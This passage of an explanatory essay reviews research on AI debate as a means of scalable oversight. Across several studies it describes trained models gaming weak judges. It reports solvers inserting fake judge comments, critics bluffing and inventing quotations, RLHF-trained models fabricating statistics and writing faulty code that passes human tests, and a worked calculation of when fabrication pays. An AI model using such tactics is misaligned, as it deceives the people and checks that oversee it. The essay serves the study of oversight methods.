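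Some people also just seem honest. Hartwig and Bond found that judgments of deception correlated 0.59 with impressions of incompetence, which suggests that seeming competent makes a speaker less likely to be judged a liar. *Sender Demeanor* (Levine, Serota and colleagues, 2011) found that the manner that makes people believable, including confidence, friendliness and involvement in the conversation, had little to do with whether they were telling the truth. In five experiments, the researchers selected some sets of interviews in which honest people seemed honest and liars seemed dishonest, and other sets in which this was reversed. Which kind of set judges saw explained up to 98% of the variation in their accuracy.

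When debate experiments assign sides at random, a naturally friendly or confident debater argues the honest side half the time, so a judge who trusts that debater for their usual manner gains nothing on average. Manner can help only if it changes with the assigned side, and a judge who meets a debater once cannot tell whether they are behaving differently from usual.

Unlike two people, two copies of the same AI model start with the same manner, so any consistent difference in tone or confidence between them should come from the side they are defending, their speaking position or chance. A small effect of dishonesty could therefore be easier to detect between them than between two people. But a trained model might learn to write the same way on both sides.

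## What debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning

A debater that learns from verdicts will repeat whatever won, whether that was good evidence or a confident tone. When experimenters assign the answers, the dishonest debater has to keep defending the wrong one, so rewarding it for winning can change only how it argues and how often the judge is right. When a debater chooses its own answer, the reward can also change which answer it gives.

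### Selecting the most persuasive speech

Khan and colleagues put debaters under pressure to win without training them. They made 20 debaters from four AI models by varying the amount of best-of-N selection and whether the debater revised its speeches after criticism. A model that had not read the story stood in for the judge and selected the speeches. In a tournament on 291 questions, each debater earned one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

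In consultancy, selection lowered the judge's accuracy because it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the correct one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to improve when defending wrong answers, because training on human feedback had left them bad at it and selection gave them a chance to find deceptive arguments.

The same models argued in the debates, so the opponent must have made a difference. Part of the explanation is that consultants argue for the correct answer only half of the time, so one who always persuades the judge leaves accuracy at 50%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge who agrees that often can be right at most 60% of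 the time, because even if it believed every consultant arguing for the correct answer, it would also have to believe at least 80% of those arguing for the wrong one.

The judge in a debate has to reject one side, so selection that makes both sides more persuasive raises accuracy only if it helps the honest side more. In these debates, the honest side had better passages to choose from and could answer false claims, but Khan and colleagues did not test how much each advantage contributed.

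Their results may also overstate what selection achieved. A debater's persuasiveness depended most on which model it was, so much of the trend reflects differences between strong and weak models. A stronger model may simply understand the story better. Selection did make individual models more persuasive, although GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond 16 candidates. Arnesen and colleagues consider the link between debater skill and judge accuracy ambiguous for debaters at GPT-4's level.

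*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect across nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but best-of-N made little difference. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

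In some of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the models chose which answer to defend. A model arguing alone, called a consultant, convinced the judge as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the correct one. In debates, where an opponent defended the other answer, judges accepted correct choices slightly less often but were much better at rejecting wrong ones. If developers used these verdicts for training, consultancy would reinforce a model's mistakes more than debate would. Kenton and colleagues did not train any debaters, so they could not see what habits training would produce.

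### Training debaters against copies of themselves

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model that had already learned to imitate debates from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The model debated copies of itself for two rounds. On each of the trained side's turns, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side's answer at the end of the debate, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches like the one with the higher reward.

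The model's estimated chance of beating an average opponent from the same training rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues report that the earlier training described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had produced no significant improvement. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy with them did not change.

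After training, debaters quoted 96% more words and consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' drop was barely statistically significant. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. The debaters' new habits also worked on GPT-4o, a judge that wasn't used in training. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

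The increase in quoting is encouraging, but the figure combines honest and dishonest debaters. Honest debaters may have found more good passages, which would have given the judge better evidence. Dishonest debaters may also have increased their quoting by the same amount, in which case the number of quotes became no better a cue to which side was honest.

In one debate, two copies of the fully trained model argued about why a family is traveling through space. Both began by saying that the story "explicitly stated" their answer, although at most one could be right. The copy arguing that the family wanted to make money later quoted a grandfather grumbling about the family's vehicle, and reasoned that buying it had been a commercial transaction. The quote was genuine but almost irrelevant to the question.

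The judge seems to have gained little from the debaters' replies to each other. Most of the benefit came from seeing a case for each answer. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, and 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants together, one for each answer, even though neither consultant had seen the other's speeches. Debate raised this only to 77%, and the judge was just as accurate after one round, when nobody could reply, as after two.

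Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent during training also matters, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a supported one, so a debater gains less from repetition or bluster. The difference in quoting is consistent with this. However, they did not train consultants whose speeches the judge compared side by side, so they could not separate this effect from other effects of having an opponent.

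### Training on approval without an opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers. The model had no opponent and chose its own answers. Its reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments. Afterward, 35 people judged the answers. They could read the text but had only three minutes per question.

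The researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgments of arguments about the same kind of stories and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. After training, people approved of the model's answers 6.0 percentage points more often with the first reward model and 9.4 points more often with the second, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second.

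With the story-based reward model, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so the increase was not simply due to less effort. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the problem was rewarding the model for approval, rather than training it.

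Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one answer and ending with the other. These contradictions were a useful sign that the answer was wrong, but after training the model's arguments were more consistent and their mistakes harder to spot. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. In an argument about academic publishing, it made up statistics, and one evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

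The researchers found something similar in programming when they rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, because human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. Training didn't make the model better at the task, but its faulty programs became harder to read and passed the kinds of tests people wrote. Evaluators accepted 47.9% of these faulty programs, up from 29.6% before training.

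The model had no opponent in these experiments. An opponent who had read the text could have pointed out an invented statistic or a missing passage. But smoothing out contradictions would also have helped a debater facing an opponent, because the opponent would have had no contradictions to point out.

### A critic that had to have a word limit

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent prevents this kind of learning. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both a solver that answers a math problem and a critic that argues the answer is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers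 had correct answers for all the problems but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

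Adding the critic kept the solver's accuracy near its peak. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With a critic, it was 74.7%, which closed about 45% of that gap. The solver still took shortcuts, but it no longer posed as the judge.

The researchers also instructed some solvers to give wrong answers. Early in training, one solver wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training overrode the instruction, and these solvers eventually became about as accurate as the others at their best. The same thing happened without a critic, although that solver later began exploiting the judge. Giving the correct answer was apparently the easier way to win, but a dishonest debater with an assigned answer can't switch to the correct one.

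These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments with no limit, its speeches grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's shorter account, adds that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers concluded that debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

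The unrestricted runs have no published figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The critic also had the last word and could tailor its attack to the solution, which may have made its extra length more effective. Two debaters who write at the same time might gain less from extra length.

The limit applied to the critic's visible speech but not to its private reasoning, and the critic received a penalty for every word over it. The limit also restricted honest criticism, since a subtle error in a proof can take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers consider this a serious drawback but did not measure it, and training went about equally well with all three limits. Short criticisms may be enough for competition math problems, where pointing out one wrong step can settle the matter, but not for questions about policy or research.

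Even with the limit, the critic learned to argue in ways the researchers disliked. It often pointed to steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. At 150 words it became more aggressive and used bold type. It demanded that the judge reject solutions because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw." Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, and critics told to attack the solution behaved the same way.

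When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its explanations to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, even though the judge could see the problem and the solution. Letting the solver reply got the judge to focus on the math again and made training more stable, but the solver also started using capital letters and making accusations.

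The DeepMind team discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver's first answer, so they accept a critic that behaves like a zealous defense attorney and even lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but it doesn't help someone who reads both sides to find out which is right, because the training that produced a better solver also produced a critic whose manner was no longer a useful guide to the truth.

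### Cues are easier to learn than content

The DeepMind team trained another critic to persuade the judge of whatever was true, rewarding it when the judge reached the correct verdict, but the critic learned slowly. A separate model with the same starting point learned to recognize correct solutions reasonably well, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn much.

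The researchers also repeated the main experiment with a fifth of the problems. Models that learned from correct answers did worse on new problems, while learning to persuade the judge carried over better. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, whereas each problem requires its own mathematics. Similarly, a debater can use a confident tone on any question but has to find evidence for each one separately. Training may therefore strengthen persuasive cues, such as tone, sooner than it improves arguments.

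Best-of-N cannot show this kind of learning, because it selects speeches for one question at a time. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used it in 2026 to study debate on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. When the researchers selected solutions only by how well they persuaded a weaker judge, accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's approval rose. This effect disappeared when the judge read a criticism first, whether it was an ordinary one or the most persuasive of many.

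This seems to conflict with the DeepMind results, in which solvers trained against an unchanging critic did no better than solvers trained without one. The difference could arise because a solver in training can learn what gets past a fixed critic and use it on every problem, whereas selecting a solution to one problem doesn't change the model. But the DeepMind experiment was preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment's could easily have missed a small benefit.

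The solver learned to exploit the DeepMind judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it judged each one alone. This counts against the idea that putting arguments together makes superficial tricks obvious. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, a judge could see that only one side had quoted the story. But two math solutions can both look complete, so the judge's choice may depend more on presentation.

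Elasky and colleagues asked in May 2026 whether debate would make a weak judge's verdicts accurate enough to use as rewards. In the three pairings where a critic helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. They consider accepting a wrong solution the more harmful mistake because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning works, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

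The critic's opening statement produced almost all of this benefit, and further replies neither helped nor hurt. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using debate this way, developers should check whether the critic recognizes mistakes better than the judge does and whether the judge tests the critic's claims. In June, they added a set of math problems and concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

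They trained no debaters, and their critic could agree with the solver. If developers rewarded a critic each time the judge rejected the solver's answer, and the judge took disagreement as proof of a mistake, the critic would learn to disagree every time. Checking a judge once, before training, would not show how it responds to a critic that has learned its habits over weeks of training.

### What it costs a dishonest debater to copy each cue

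A cue stays reliable under this kind of training only if copying it hurts the dishonest side more than it helps. The table separates experimentally tested claims from inferences. The observations about critics and solvers come from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and those about quoting come from Arnesen and colleagues.

| Cue | Cost of copying it | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
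| Length | Almost nothing | Without a word limit, a trained critic wrote more and won almost every time | Debaters with assigned answers would do the same |
| Tone | Almost nothing | Trained critics and solvers both adopted emphatic, accusing language | The tone itself won votes |
| Debater confidence | Almost nothing, unless someone exposes a mistake | Trained solvers adopted authoritative language, and trained critics bluffed | An opponent who can reply makes bluffing too risky |
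| Number of quotes | Little when the source is long | Training nearly doubled the words quoted by both sides combined | The dishonest side can keep up with the honest side |
| Checkable detail | More, if the judge or opponent checks | A critic facing a weak judge invented details freely | Reliable checking would stop it |
| Concessions that matter | Often the whole debate | Trained critics almost stopped conceding | Honest debaters can afford concessions that dishonest ones cannot |

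A dishonest debater can easily find supporting quotes because a long text contains many passages that fit more than one answer. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges saw only a small part of each story, so a dishonest debater had plenty left to quote. With a one-page source, the dishonest side might run out of usable passages, though no experiment has tested this by varying the source's length.

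Whether inventing a detail helps a debater depends on how likely someone is to expose it. Suppose an invented detail raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if nobody challenges it and lowers it by 30 if the opponent proves it false. Inventing it then improves the debater's overall chance of winning whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. The DeepMind critic that invented quotations risked very little, because it usually spoke last and the judge barely checked. GPT-4o also risked very little when it added detail to lies in Kleinberg and colleagues' experiment. Details that are both checkable and relevant should be the riskiest for a dishonest debater, because the text contains fewer true ones that support the wrong answer.

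A debater can probably admit to a small error, such as a misremembered name, without weakening its case, and one that learned that judges like modesty could do this routinely. If the verdict depends on the conceded point, an honest debater may still have enough evidence to win, but a dishonest one often will not. This difference is useful only if judges give credit for such concessions, and the judge in "Jupiter's Joke" punished them instead. If judges punish concessions, training will discourage honest and dishonest debaters alike from making them.
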